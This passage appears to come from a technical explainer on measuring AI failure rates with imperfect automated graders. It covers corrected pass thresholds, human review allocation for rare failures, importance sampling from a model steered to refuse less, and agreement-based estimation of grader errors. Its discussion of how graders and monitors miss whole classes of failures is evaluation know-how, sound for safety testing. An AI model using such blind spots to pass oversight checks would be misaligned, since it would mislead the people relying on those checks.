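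The tester first estimates the grader's error rates, which gives s = 95% and f = 5%. The next step translates the limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate:

p_L = f + (s − f)L

Here p_L is 27.5%, the flagged rate of a system that fails exactly 25% of the time, if the estimates of s and f are right.

The tester then lowers the threshold to allow for chance:

c = p_L − 1.645 × √[p_L(1 − p_L)/n + L² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − L)² f(1 − f)/m₀]

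The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of error in one direction. The three terms under the root are the Rogan-Gladen variance terms with θ set to L, for the n graded outputs, the m₁ labelled failures and the m₀ labelled acceptable outputs. In the example, c is 23.8%.

Finally, the tester compares the flagged rate with c. The system passes if the grader flags 2,381 or fewer of the 10,000 outputs, which corresponds to a corrected failure rate below about 21%.

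The human-only test doesn't use the grader, and a system passes if it has 17 or fewer failures among the 100 labelled outputs. The system in the example had 20, so it would not pass.

### What it costs not to know the error rates

If the tester knew s and f exactly, the last two terms under the root would vanish and the threshold would rise from 23.8% to 26.8%. The formulas give these approximate chances of passing for a grader with s = 95% and f = 5%:

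| True failure rate | Human labels only | Grader, estimated error rates | Grader, known error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 15% | 76% | 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 27% | 64% | over 99% |
| 23% | 9% | 20% | 99% |

Feng and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the "oracle gap", where the oracle is an imaginary tester who knows s and f. They prove that the gap remains even with an unlimited number of graded outputs.

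They also derive a condition for the grader to be worth using at all. With large samples, the noisy test passes more safe systems than the human-only test if

J² > [L² s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − L)² f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)]

where J is s − f. For a limit of 25%, a true failure rate of 15% and a sensitivity of 95%, f must be below about 12%. The derivation uses a smaller safety margin for the human-only test than that test really has. With the real margin, the grader helps up to an f of about 15%.

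### The experiments

In simulations with the 25% limit, the noisy test passed unsafe systems no more than 5% of the time, even with graders that wrongly flagged half of acceptable outputs. But such graders were of little use. With s at 95%, the noisy test clearly beat human labels alone when f was 5%, but did no better or worse when f was 50%.

Feng and colleagues then used three public datasets, drawing new samples 1,000 times for each comparison. For two of them, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, small language models classified whether online comments were toxic or hateful, and a failure was a wrong classification. Only the third, SafeRLHF, involved grading generated text. It has safety labels for replies by Alpaca-7B, an early open model. On all three, false passes stayed at about 5%, and more safe systems passed when the grader was better.

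Tests based on PPI usually passed more safe systems than the noisy test, especially when the grader was poor. The noisy test uses the human labels only to estimate s and f. PPI also uses the share of labelled outputs that failed, which is direct evidence about θ. Feng and colleagues accept passing fewer safe systems because a tester can use separate estimates of s and f to see what is wrong with a grader. No method beat the version of the noisy test that uses known error rates.

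Restricting s and f in advance to ranges that the tester believes contain the true rates narrowed the gap, most of all with fewer than 50 labels. But if the true rates lie outside those ranges, the test may pass too many unsafe systems.

These experiments provide little evidence about rare failures. In the hate speech examples that Feng and colleagues describe in detail, the classifier was wrong 41% of the time.

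### How firm the 5% is

*Noisy but Valid* describes its control of false passes as a finite-sample guarantee, meaning that it holds for samples of any size. The theorem gives a weaker guarantee, limiting the chance of a false pass to 5% plus an error term of unstated size that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, 1/√m₁ and 1/√m₀. The error term is needed because the formula treats the estimates as normally distributed, which is only roughly true in small samples.

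Suppose a grader never raises a false alarm but catches only 70% of failures, and its calibration sample contains 20 failures. There is a 10.7% chance that it catches 17 or more of them, which makes the threshold too high. With enough graded outputs, a system exactly at the limit will then pass, so the chance of a false pass is about twice the intended 5%.

The normal approximation can be too lenient when failures are rare, even if humans label every output. At a limit of 0.1%, a system passes under the approximation after 2,703 human-labelled outputs with no failures, although a system at the limit has a 6.7% chance of producing such a run. The exact calculation requires 2,995. Feng and colleagues say their approximation may be imprecise for rare failures or very small calibration samples, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds, which come from the exact binomial probabilities. *Sound Probabilistic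 Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies these bounds to the probability that a model produces harmful text. Heisey and colleagues prefer them as a standard for disease surveillance because they never give less than the stated confidence.

The noisy test combines three estimated rates, so exact bounds for a single rate are not enough. Researchers who estimate how many people carry antibodies to a disease have the same difficulty. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (2021) reports that standard intervals were erratic at realistic sample sizes. A method with a finite-sample guarantee was reliable but gave longer intervals, so a test based on it would pass fewer safe systems.

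The 5% is also an error rate over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the human labelling. The theorem is worded as if the labelled sample were fixed, but its proof averages over the errors in estimating s and f. One of the hate speech examples shows the difference. The limit was 30%, so the classifier, with its 41% error rate, should not have passed. In a calibration sample of 25 comments, the grader happened to flag 9 of the 17 correct classifications, so f was estimated at 53%, which raised the translated limit to 67%. The flagged rate was 45%, so the classifier passed. In another sample of 25, the same grader's estimated f was zero.

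Grading new outputs wouldn't correct such a mistake, because it comes from the calibration sample. A tester who reuses an unlucky sample for several systems may wrongly pass them all. Feng and colleagues also warn against using the same labels to choose a grader and then calibrate it, because the chosen grader may have scored best partly by luck.

The test also assumes that the tester fixes the sample sizes in advance. A tester who checks after every batch and stops at the first passing result gives an unsafe system many chances to pass by luck. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes a method that lets the tester stop at any time. Its validity depends on people checking randomly chosen outputs, not on the grader's accuracy. In simulations, it remained valid even when all the graders failed together on about 8% of cases.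 Poor graders only increase the number of human labels needed.

### A limit of 0.1%

Safety limits are often far below 25%. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, gives its top grade only to systems with at most 0.1% violating responses. A group of model graders judges the replies to 12,000 prompts, and MLCommons designed the group to miss few violations, even if it raises many false alarms. The benchmark compares the flagged rate directly with the limit. If the false alarm rate f were 1%, a system that never failed would get about 120 flags, ten times the 12 that the top grade allows.

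The noisy test corrects for these false alarms, but it needs a great many labels to do so. With the earlier grader (s = 90%, f = 1%), a system at the limit gets only about nine more flags per 10,000 outputs than a system with no failures. Any error in the estimate of f can hide that difference or make one appear where none exists.

For a system with no failures to have an even chance of passing, the safety margin must be no larger than this difference of 0.089 percentage points. With unlimited graded outputs and a well-measured sensitivity, almost all the uncertainty comes from f:

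1.645 × √[(0.999² × 0.01 × 0.99)/m₀] = 0.00089

Solving for m₀ gives about 34,000 labelled acceptable outputs. An 80% chance of passing takes about 77,000.

Without the grader, people could label 2,995 outputs and pass the system if none failed. If the labels are correct, a system that never fails would be certain to pass. If the 34,000 labelled outputs were a random sample from the same system, they would be enough to support a limit of about 0.009%, so the tester would have no reason to use the grader.

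The grader makes the test harder because the tester must estimate the failure rate from a small difference between two uncertain rates, rather than count failures directly. A person who labels outputs correctly reports no failures among acceptable ones, so even a few real failures stand out. The grader wrongly flags some acceptable outputs, and the tester must measure this false-alarm rate very precisely before subtracting it. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because even with a grader that caught every failure, the tester would need about 27,000 labels for an even chance of showing that the failure rate is below the limit.

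False positives increase the number of tests needed, even when the error rates are known. In *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, Handali and Pawitan (2012) calculated how many people health workers must test to show, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% have a tapeworm infection. With a false positive rate of 4%, a region with no infections needs about 5,000 tests for an 80% chance of passing. With a false positive rate of 2%, it needs about half as many.

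With unknown error rates and a limit of 0.1%, the number of human labels also falls roughly in proportion to f. These figures are for a grader with 90% sensitivity and a system with no failures:

| False positive rate | Labels for a 50% chance of passing | Labels for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34,000 | 77,000 |
| 0.5% | 17,000 | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,300 | 7,600 |
| 0.05% | 1,700 | 3,800 |
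| 0.04% | 1,300 | 3,000 |

The grader saves labels when f is below about 0.09% for an even chance of passing, or below 0.04% for an 80% chance. The lowest rows are rough because such a small sample would contain only about one false alarm. For an even chance, the break-even f is close to sL, so it falls with the limit. The FAR.AI and DeepSeek graders described earlier both have an f of 2.3%, about 25 times too high for a limit of 0.1%. MagicSchool's revised graders reached 0.09%, but on the cases the team had used to adjust them.

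PPI++ would avoid most of the harm but offer little benefit. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the squared correlation between this grader's verdicts and the human labels is about 0.07, so the grader can replace at most about 8% of the labels. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) suggests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a grader is worthwhile when the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2.

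A large calibration sample could still be worthwhile if the tester reuses it across versions of a system. Over a dozen versions, 34,000 labels come to fewer than 3,000 per version. But the false positive rate could vary by no more than a few hundredths of a percentage point between versions. Having people check every flag avoids this requirement.

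## Where to spend human review when failures are rare

When people check every output the grader flags, false alarms take up reviewing time but don't distort the measured failure rate. The grader only helps the tester choose which outputs people should read, and people decide which of those are failures. They also need to read some of the outputs the grader passed, because any failures it missed are among them.

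### What unflagged outputs can hide

Suppose a grader flags 1,100 of 100,000 outputs, and people read all the flagged ones and confirm 60 failures. If the grader missed no failures, the failure rate across the 100,000 outputs is 0.06%.

To look for missed failures, people read 3,000 outputs chosen at random from the 98,900 unflagged ones, and find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged outputs, or about 99, could still be failures. The 95% upper limit for the whole set is therefore (60 + 99)/100,000, or about 0.16%.

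If the reviewers make no mistakes, all the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs. Only reading more of them can lower the limit:

| Unflagged outputs read, no failures found | Missed failures still possible | Upper limit for the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 297 | 0.36% |
| 3,000 | 99 | 0.16% |
| 7,400 | 40 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 10 | 0.07% |

The grader did little to lower the upper limit on the failure rate. If the 60 failures it found were the only ones, a random sample of 4,100 outputs from the whole set would contain two or three on average, giving an upper limit of 0.15% or 0.19%. The grader helped mainly by finding failures for people to study, and those 60 failures also show that the rate is at least 0.06%. Its sensitivity remains very uncertain, because it may have caught anywhere from 38% of the failures (60 of 159) to all of them.

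A single label on an unflagged output can change the estimate substantially. If reviewers had found one failure among the 3,000, it would have represented about 33 in the whole group and raised the estimate from 0.06% to 0.09%. Wrongly labeling one output a failure would have the same effect, so a second person should check any failure found among the unflagged outputs.

### Weighting the groups

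This design is an example of stratified sampling, in which the tester divides the outputs into groups and samples each one separately. The estimate is

θ = Σ Wₕrₕ

where Wₕ is the share of all outputs in group h and rₕ is the share of reviewed outputs in that group that failed. In the example, this is 0.011 × 60/1,100 + 0.989 × 0, or 0.06%. Simply dividing the 60 failures by the 4,100 reviewed outputs would give 1.5%, because people read all the flagged outputs but only 3% of the others.

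The weighted estimate is unbiased as long as each group gets at least one label, because a random sample from a group has, on average, the same failure rate as the whole group, and the tester knows the group sizes exactly. A poor grader therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

If people can't read every flagged output, the tester must divide the labels between the groups. Proportional allocation gives each group a share of the labels equal to its share of the outputs. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimizes the variance of the estimate:

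nₕ = n × Nₕσₕ / Σ Nⱼσⱼ

Here n is the total number of labels, Nₕ is the number of outputs in group h, and σₕ is the standard deviation of the labels in that group. For a group with failure rate θₕ, σₕ is √(θₕ(1 − θₕ)), which is largest when half the outputs fail.

Suppose the tester uses the grader's scores to split the unflagged outputs into two groups and has 4,000 labels to spend.

| Group | Outputs | Failures | Labels, proportional | Labels, Neyman |
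|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,100 | 60 | 44 | 561 |
| Unflagged, borderline score | 8,900 | 45 | 356 | 1,418 |
| Unflagged, low score | 90,000 | 9 | 3,600 | 2,021 |

The true failure rate is 0.114%. The standard error is 0.052 percentage points for a simple random sample, 0.051 for proportional allocation and 0.026 for Neyman allocation. A simple random sample would need about 14,000 labels to match the standard error of Neyman allocation.

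In practice, the tester has to guess the failure rates. A tester who assumed that the low-score group had no failures would label none of its outputs, and so couldn't find out if that was wrong.

Neyman allocation also isn't designed to give a low upper limit on missed failures. Its 2,021 labels in the low-score group would usually include no failures, and the upper limit would then be about 134. Proportional allocation puts 3,600 labels in that group, and if none were failures, the limit would be only 75.

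### Giving each output its own probability

A tester can also sample without groups, giving each output its own chance of selection based on its score. Hansen and Hurwitz published the standard estimate for this design in 1943. If output i has probability qᵢ of selection at each of m draws from N outputs, then

θ = (1/m) Σ yᵢ/(Nqᵢ)

where the sum covers the m selected outputs, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Dividing by qᵢ cancels the uneven selection. On average, each draw contributes qᵢ × yᵢ/(Nqᵢ) = yᵢ/N for output i, which is exactly its share of the failure rate. An output that is four times as likely to be selected therefore counts a quarter as much each time. The method requires every output to have some chance of selection, and the tester must record the probabilities.

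### Measuring rare violations at Facebook and Pinterest

Social media companies use such designs to estimate how much content breaks their rules. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's system for measuring the violations that remain after automatic removal. For some policies, these make up between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 items. People label about 1,000 items a day for each policy. At a rate of one in 10,000, a random sample of that size would contain a violation on only about one day in ten. Even when the sampling favours some items over others, reviewers find no violations on many days.

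Facebook therefore reports an upper limit, set so that the true rate has a 97.5% probability of being no higher. The simpler of its two methods pools about 30 days of labels and divides them into 5 to 10 groups by classifier score. It adds one imaginary violation and one imaginary acceptable item, each split equally among the groups, then weights the groups by their share of all items.

The imaginary items keep the limit above zero when people find no violations. Facebook's previous method, bootstrapping, repeatedly drew samples from the labelled items, so its limit was zero if none of them was a violation. In simulations with a true rate of 0.03%, the new method's limit was too low about 2.5% of the time, as intended, with more than 20,000 labels. With a true rate of 0.26% and a more variable classifier, it needed 50,000 labels to achieve this.

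The method also assumes that a group's violation rate is probably near zero or one. If there are five groups and one has no violations among 3,000 labels, the method's formula puts the upper limit on that group's violation rate at about 0.036%, while the exact calculation gives 0.12% at the same confidence. A safety claim based on the lower figure would need evidence for the assumption.

Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating content, so a popular post counts more than one that few people saw. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the weight that determines a post's chance of selection:

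w = views × (scoreᵞ + ε)

The score comes from a safety model, and the small constant ε ensures that every viewed post has some chance of selection. With γ = 0, the score has no effect. Pinterest uses γ = 1, and its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone.

In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because the estimate depended too heavily on a few posts with very large weights. When the team made the scores less informative, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate had almost no bias.

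At Pinterest, a language model assigns most of the labels and people check samples of them. This has cut the cost per 1,000 labels by about 95% and delivers results within a day instead of days or weeks. Three policy areas get between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, enough to detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next.

However, when violations are rare, the language model's false positives can make up most of the estimate. Pinterest therefore has people label a subsample, drawn with the same selection probabilities, to monitor the model's error rates. It normally reports the uncorrected rate, but applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. If the measured rate jumps, the team relabels the same posts and sends those with the most influence on the estimate to experts.

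Checking whether the false positive rate has reached that threshold takes many labels. At a measured rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 0.01%. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 30,000 acceptable posts and find no false positives to show that the rate is below it. Pinterest mainly wants to detect changes, and a steady false positive rate wouldn't create a false trend. A developer who needs to show that the rate is below a fixed limit can't rely on this.

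### When active selection is worth the trouble

Active testing uses predictions about each output to decide which ones people should label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how often to buy an expensive label when a cheap verdict is available for every output. Let e be the grader's overall error rate, V = θ(1 − θ) the variance of the true labels, and c₉ and cₕ the costs of a grader verdict and a human label. The best fixed share of outputs to label is

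√[(c₉/cₕ) × e/(V − e)]

This applies only if e is below V × cₕ/(cₕ + c₉). Otherwise, the tester should rely on human labels alone.

Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and its verdicts cost a thousandth as much as human labels. If 5% of outputs fail, people should label about 2% of all outputs. If 0.1% fail, the grader's error rate is about ten times V, so under the formula its verdicts should not be used at all. They could still help choose which outputs to label in a stratified sample, because the formula applies to estimates that include the verdicts, as PPI estimates do.

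The active version is more likely to label an output when the grader's expected error on it is larger. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, it matched the accuracy of using expensive labels alone with about 40% of the budget. The expensive labels came from repeated verdicts by another language model, so this test involved no human reviewers. Active selection usually did only slightly better than labelling a fixed random share. It helped more when the researchers kept only the comparisons on which the grader was most or least certain.

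Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a smaller model to guess which groups need more labels. It answers each question ten times, and the semantic entropy of its answers determines which of five groups the question joins. The number of labels for a group is proportional to

Nₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75)

where pₕ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. With 70 labels, this reduced mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random selection, and on average it saved 22.9% of the labels.

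The square root can't exceed 0.5, so no group gets more than about 1.67 times as many labels per question as another (1.25/0.75). This cap limits the harm if the smaller model is misleading, but also the gain when a few outputs are much riskier than the rest. All the tests used questions with checkable answers, but a smaller model's uncertainty may be a poor guide to which advice is dangerous.

Methods that weight each output separately have had mixed results. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025), one such method reduced estimation error by a median of 32% on text classification. Liu, Liu and colleagues tried adapted versions on generated answers, but these did not beat random selection. The researchers attribute this to the smaller model sometimes being confident where the tested model was not. Such questions were unlikely to be selected,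 so they received a very large weight when they were.

### Comparison with simple stratification

A new method for choosing which outputs humans review may beat random selection but still do worse than a simpler use of the same scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* using existing human labels, revealing each label only when a method selected that output. Their baseline divides outputs into ten groups by score, samples each group in proportion to its size and weights the results.

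The clearest results come from 19 question-answering systems, where people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. With about 250 labels per system, the active method RobustASI beat random selection within its own procedure for 18 systems, but it beat simple stratification for only four. Another active method beat stratification for seven. RobustASI went over its label budget in about 48% of runs because it controls only the expected number of labels.

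Using scores to approximate Neyman allocation reduced mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. The change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, one group had automatic scores close to 1, so the method estimated that its labels would be nearly identical and cut their number from 25 to 5, although people had judged 23% of the answers in that group unsupported.

A pilot can replace such guesses with real labels, but small pilots are noisy. When a pilot determined the allocation, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time, even for an unbiased estimate. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling in five to ten groups, unless relevant past labels support something more complicated.

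The outcomes in these tests were much more common than most safety failures. When failures are rare, proportional sampling may barely help, as in the example with 4,000 labels, while extra labels for flagged outputs can help a lot. But confident scores can be as misleading for unflagged outputs as they were for the unsupported answers. A reasonable design fixes the group allocations in advance, has people read most or all of the flagged outputs, and uses the remaining labels mainly for unflagged outputs.

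### Sending individual verdicts to a person

Some testers need to know which verdicts to trust, as well as the overall failure rate. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, calculate a risk score for each majority decision by a panel of model graders, without using human labels. It combines three signals:

- how evenly the panel's preferences are divided
- how uncertain each grader is and how far its confidence differs from what the other graders' responses predict
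- how much the preferences change when the tester swaps the order of the answers or alters the rubric

Each signal becomes a percentile, z, relative to other cases, and the risk score is

1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

Percentiles of 90%, 50% and 20% give a risk score of 0.66. On the three largest benchmarks, the panel was wrong in 19% to 34% of all cases, but in only 6% to 20% of the half of cases with the lowest risk scores. People reviewing only the riskier half would still have missed 14% to 28% of the panel's errors.

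The score catches some errors that the graders share, but it may miss an error that every grader makes confidently and consistently. People should therefore also review a random sample of the low-risk verdicts.

### Finding new failures

A sample that gives a good estimate of the failure rate can miss more than half of the prompts that cause failures. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of replies that failed was 7.50% with five replies per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554.

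They then trained a program on the first five replies to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% of these prompts that the program ranked most likely to fail contained 25.4% of the failures found in the longer test, compared with 10% expected from random selection. A much simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed, did almost as well.

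An automated grader judged the replies. If its errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.1% over 150 replies would flag about 14% of prompts that never really fail. In the longer test, the grader flagged 16% of the apparently safe prompts. It flagged far fewer of another model's prompts, which suggests that its false positive rate can be lower, but people should confirm the newly found failures.

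The failure rate among the top-ranked prompts isn't an estimate for the whole set, because the ranking is designed to put risky prompts first. Reweighting can't correct this, because the lower-ranked prompts had no chance of being selected. A tester who wants both an estimate and new failures should use some of the reviews on a random sample and the rest on a targeted search.

### Making failures more common

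If a model almost never fails on a prompt, even perfect selection leaves people with few failures to examine. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing replies from a less safe version of the model, then reweighting them to estimate how often the original would fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create this version by changing the model's internal activations as it writes, for example to weaken its tendency to refuse. They choose settings that should keep the variance of the estimate low.

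For k replies to one prompt, the estimate is

θ = (1/k) Σ vᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where vᵢ is 1 if the grader flags reply xᵢ and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions would write exactly that reply. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version once in ten. If all harmful replies have the same weight, each counts for 0.001. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 would be harmful, and the estimate would be 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.01%. The original would produce no harmful replies in 500 attempts about 95% of the time.

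In tests on small open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling to produce matching estimates. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack. It also estimates the risk for one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for real use also needs a representative sample of prompts.

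Importance sampling doesn't correct grader errors. On average, the reweighted estimate equals the rate at which the grader flags the original model's outputs, not the rate at which they fail. If 0.01% of outputs fail, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 0.1% of good outputs, the estimate averages about 0.11%, which is 11 times the true rate.

False alarms also make the estimate erratic. In the example, the 450 acceptable replies have a weight of about 1.11 each, because the original produces such replies slightly more often than the unsafe version does. One false alarm among them would raise the estimate from 0.01% to 0.23%. About 36% of tests would contain at least one such false alarm, and the other 64% would show no sign of the problem.

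The estimate scales with the grader's sensitivity, so missed failures lower it. It can also be too low if the original model sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does. Such failures have large weights but are usually missing from the sample, so the estimate can look precise even though it omits them.

Importance sampling makes correcting false alarms much less work for human reviewers. Finding 50 harmful replies by direct sampling would take about 500,000 attempts, and the grader would wrongly flag about 500 harmless ones. With the unsafe version, reviewers would have about 50 flags to read, nearly all of them real. They should start with the flags that have the largest weights, since a mistake there changes the estimate most.

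## Estimating grader accuracy without reference labels

All the corrections described so far need people to label some outputs. A tester without labels can still run several graders on the same outputs and see how often they agree. Under strong assumptions, the pattern of agreement is enough to calculate each grader's error rates and the system's failure rate. These assumptions often fail for language models, and the tester may not be able to detect this from the verdicts alone.

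### What agreement reveals

Medical researchers often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no way to learn who really has it. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give the example of three experienced readers who examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. Each reader decided independently whether the lining of the lungs had thickened.

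| Who reported thickening | Men |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 |
| Reader 1 only | 23 |
| Reader 2 only | 59 |
| Reader 3 only | 21 |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 |
| All three | 34 |

Reader 1 reported thickening in 88 men and reader 3 in 85. If their reports were unrelated, both would have reported it in about four men, but they did so in 53. The calculation assumes that the true state of the men's lungs is the only reason for this extra agreement. This assumption, called conditional independence, means that among items with the same true label, one grader's errors don't help predict another's.

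In the terms used for graders, let v be 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and let p be a grader's flagged rate. The extra agreement between graders 1 and 2 is their covariance, c₁₂, the average of (v₁ − p₁)(v₂ − p₂) over all outputs. Under conditional independence,

c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂

where θ is the failure rate and J is Youden's J. Each of the three pairs gives an equation like this, and combining them removes graders 2 and 3:

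c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = θ(1 − θ)J₁²

One more equation separates θ from J. If t is the average of (v₁ − p₁)(v₂ − p₂)(v₃ − p₃), then

t²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)²/[θ(1 − θ)]

For the X-rays, the left side is 15.4, so about 5.4% of the men had thickening. Reader 1's J is then 0.75. Because p₁ = f₁ + J₁θ, reader 1's false positive rate is 1.1% and sensitivity is 76.5%. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas of this kind, which use only the two-way and three-way agreement between tests.

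Walter and Irwig obtained the same values by maximum likelihood. Reader 3 was about as accurate as reader 1, while reader 2 had a sensitivity of 64.4% and a false positive rate of 3.5%. The estimates are imprecise even with 1,692 men. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 1% to 10% for the share with thickening and about 55% to 98% for reader 1's sensitivity.

### Counting equations and unknowns

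Three graders can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three false positive rates and the failure rate. Two graders give only three free frequencies for five unknowns, so many different combinations of error rates fit the data equally well.

*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates without reference labels if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease.

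| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 1 | 3 |
| Two graders | 3 | 5 |
| Two graders, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three graders | 7 | 7 |
| Four graders | 15 | 9 |

The populations must have different failure rates, because otherwise the second only repeats the equations from the first. Each grader's error rates must also be the same in both populations. A tester might use ordinary requests as one population and attacks as the other. The failure rates would probably differ, but the error rates might differ too. For example, the detector of hijacked agents described earlier raised almost twice as many false alarms on failed attacks as on ordinary runs.

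Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a solution. If one of three graders has a J of zero, it agrees with the others only by chance, which leaves only two useful graders. With four or more graders, the tester has more frequencies than unknowns and can check how well the model fits. Walter and Irwig suggest using three to five graders.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The standard method for larger panels comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They developed it for medical records, and one of their examples had five anaesthetists rating patients' fitness for surgery. It is a latent class model, which treats the true label as unobserved and infers it together with the graders' error rates. For yes-or-no verdicts, it works as follows:

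1. Give each output i a starting probability qᵢ of being a failure, such as the share of graders that flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels. The failure rate θ is the average of qᵢ. Grader j's sensitivity is sⱼ = Σ qᵢvᵢⱼ / Σ qᵢ, and its false positive rate is fⱼ = Σ (1 − qᵢ)vᵢⱼ / Σ (1 − qᵢ).
3. Use Bayes' theorem to update each probability: qᵢ = θAᵢ / [θAᵢ + (1 − θ)Bᵢ]. Aᵢ is the probability of output i's verdicts if it is a failure. To calculate it, multiply together sⱼ for every grader that flagged the output and 1 − sⱼ for every grader that passed it. Bᵢ is the same product with fⱼ in place of sⱼ.
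4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Step 3 gives more weight to accurate graders. With the X-ray estimates, a man has a 27% chance of thickening if only reader 1 reported it, but a 6% chance if only reader 2 did. A majority vote would count him as healthy in either case.

The algorithm assumes that every output is either a failure or acceptable, and that each grader has one sensitivity for all failures and one false positive rate for all acceptable outputs. It also assumes that the graders' verdicts are independent of each other, given whether the output is a failure.

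Finally, the graders must be better than chance. Suppose a system fails 5% of the time and every grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 6%. A system that fails 95% of the time would produce the same distribution of verdicts if its graders had a sensitivity of 6% and a false positive rate of 80%. The tester has to rule out one of these explanations, usually by assuming that each grader's sensitivity exceeds its false positive rate (J > 0).

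The algorithm also needs many outputs, because on a five-point scale it must estimate 25 error probabilities for each grader. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared it with averaging five graders' scores. On 1,600 news summaries, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.555, compared with 0.521 for the average. On sets of only 50 summaries, the figures were 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn's alternative, which needs five parameters per grader instead of 25, reached 0.550 on the sets of 50.

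### Failures that no grader can see

Suppose system A fails 5% of the time, and the graders treat its failures differently from acceptable outputs. System B has the same failures, but another 10% of its outputs contain a fluent fabrication. Each grader flags these fabrications as often as it flags acceptable outputs, and the graders flag them in the same combinations.

Let V, H and A be the frequencies of the verdict patterns for visible failures, hidden failures and acceptable outputs. The pattern frequencies for system B are

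0.05V + 0.10H + 0.85A

H is the same as A, so this equals 0.05V + 0.95A. System A gives the same result, so the two systems produce identical data.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| True failure rate | 5% | 15% |
| Estimated sensitivity of each grader | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity of each grader | 80% | 31% |

The last row assumes that each grader flags 80% of visible failures and 6% of acceptable outputs. In system B, each grader flags 4.6 of every 15 failures.

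No other algorithm could do better from the verdicts alone, because it would receive the same input for both systems. Adding more outputs, or more graders with the same blind spot, would not help. A check of the model's fit would find nothing wrong, since the model describes the verdicts perfectly. The algorithm has found two groups of outputs that the graders treat differently, but these groups don't match the tester's definition of failure. Conversely, if every grader fails a certain kind of harmless reply, the algorithm will count those replies as failures.

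Real graders may catch at least some failures of every kind, but they can miss almost all failures of a particular kind. Other language models also missed nearly all of the ten harmful replies that Jev had missed.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

Conditional independence can also fail when only some graders share errors. Suppose graders A, B and C each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 6%, and the system fails 5% of the time. C errs independently, but A and B always give the same verdict, perhaps because they are two versions of one model.

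If the graders are better than chance, the equations have only one solution for these data. In that solution, A and B are perfect, the failure rate is 9.7%, and C catches only 37% of failures. These estimates are wrong because the algorithm counts agreement between A and B as accuracy. The estimated failure rate is nearly twice the true rate, and C, the only independent grader, gets the worst score.

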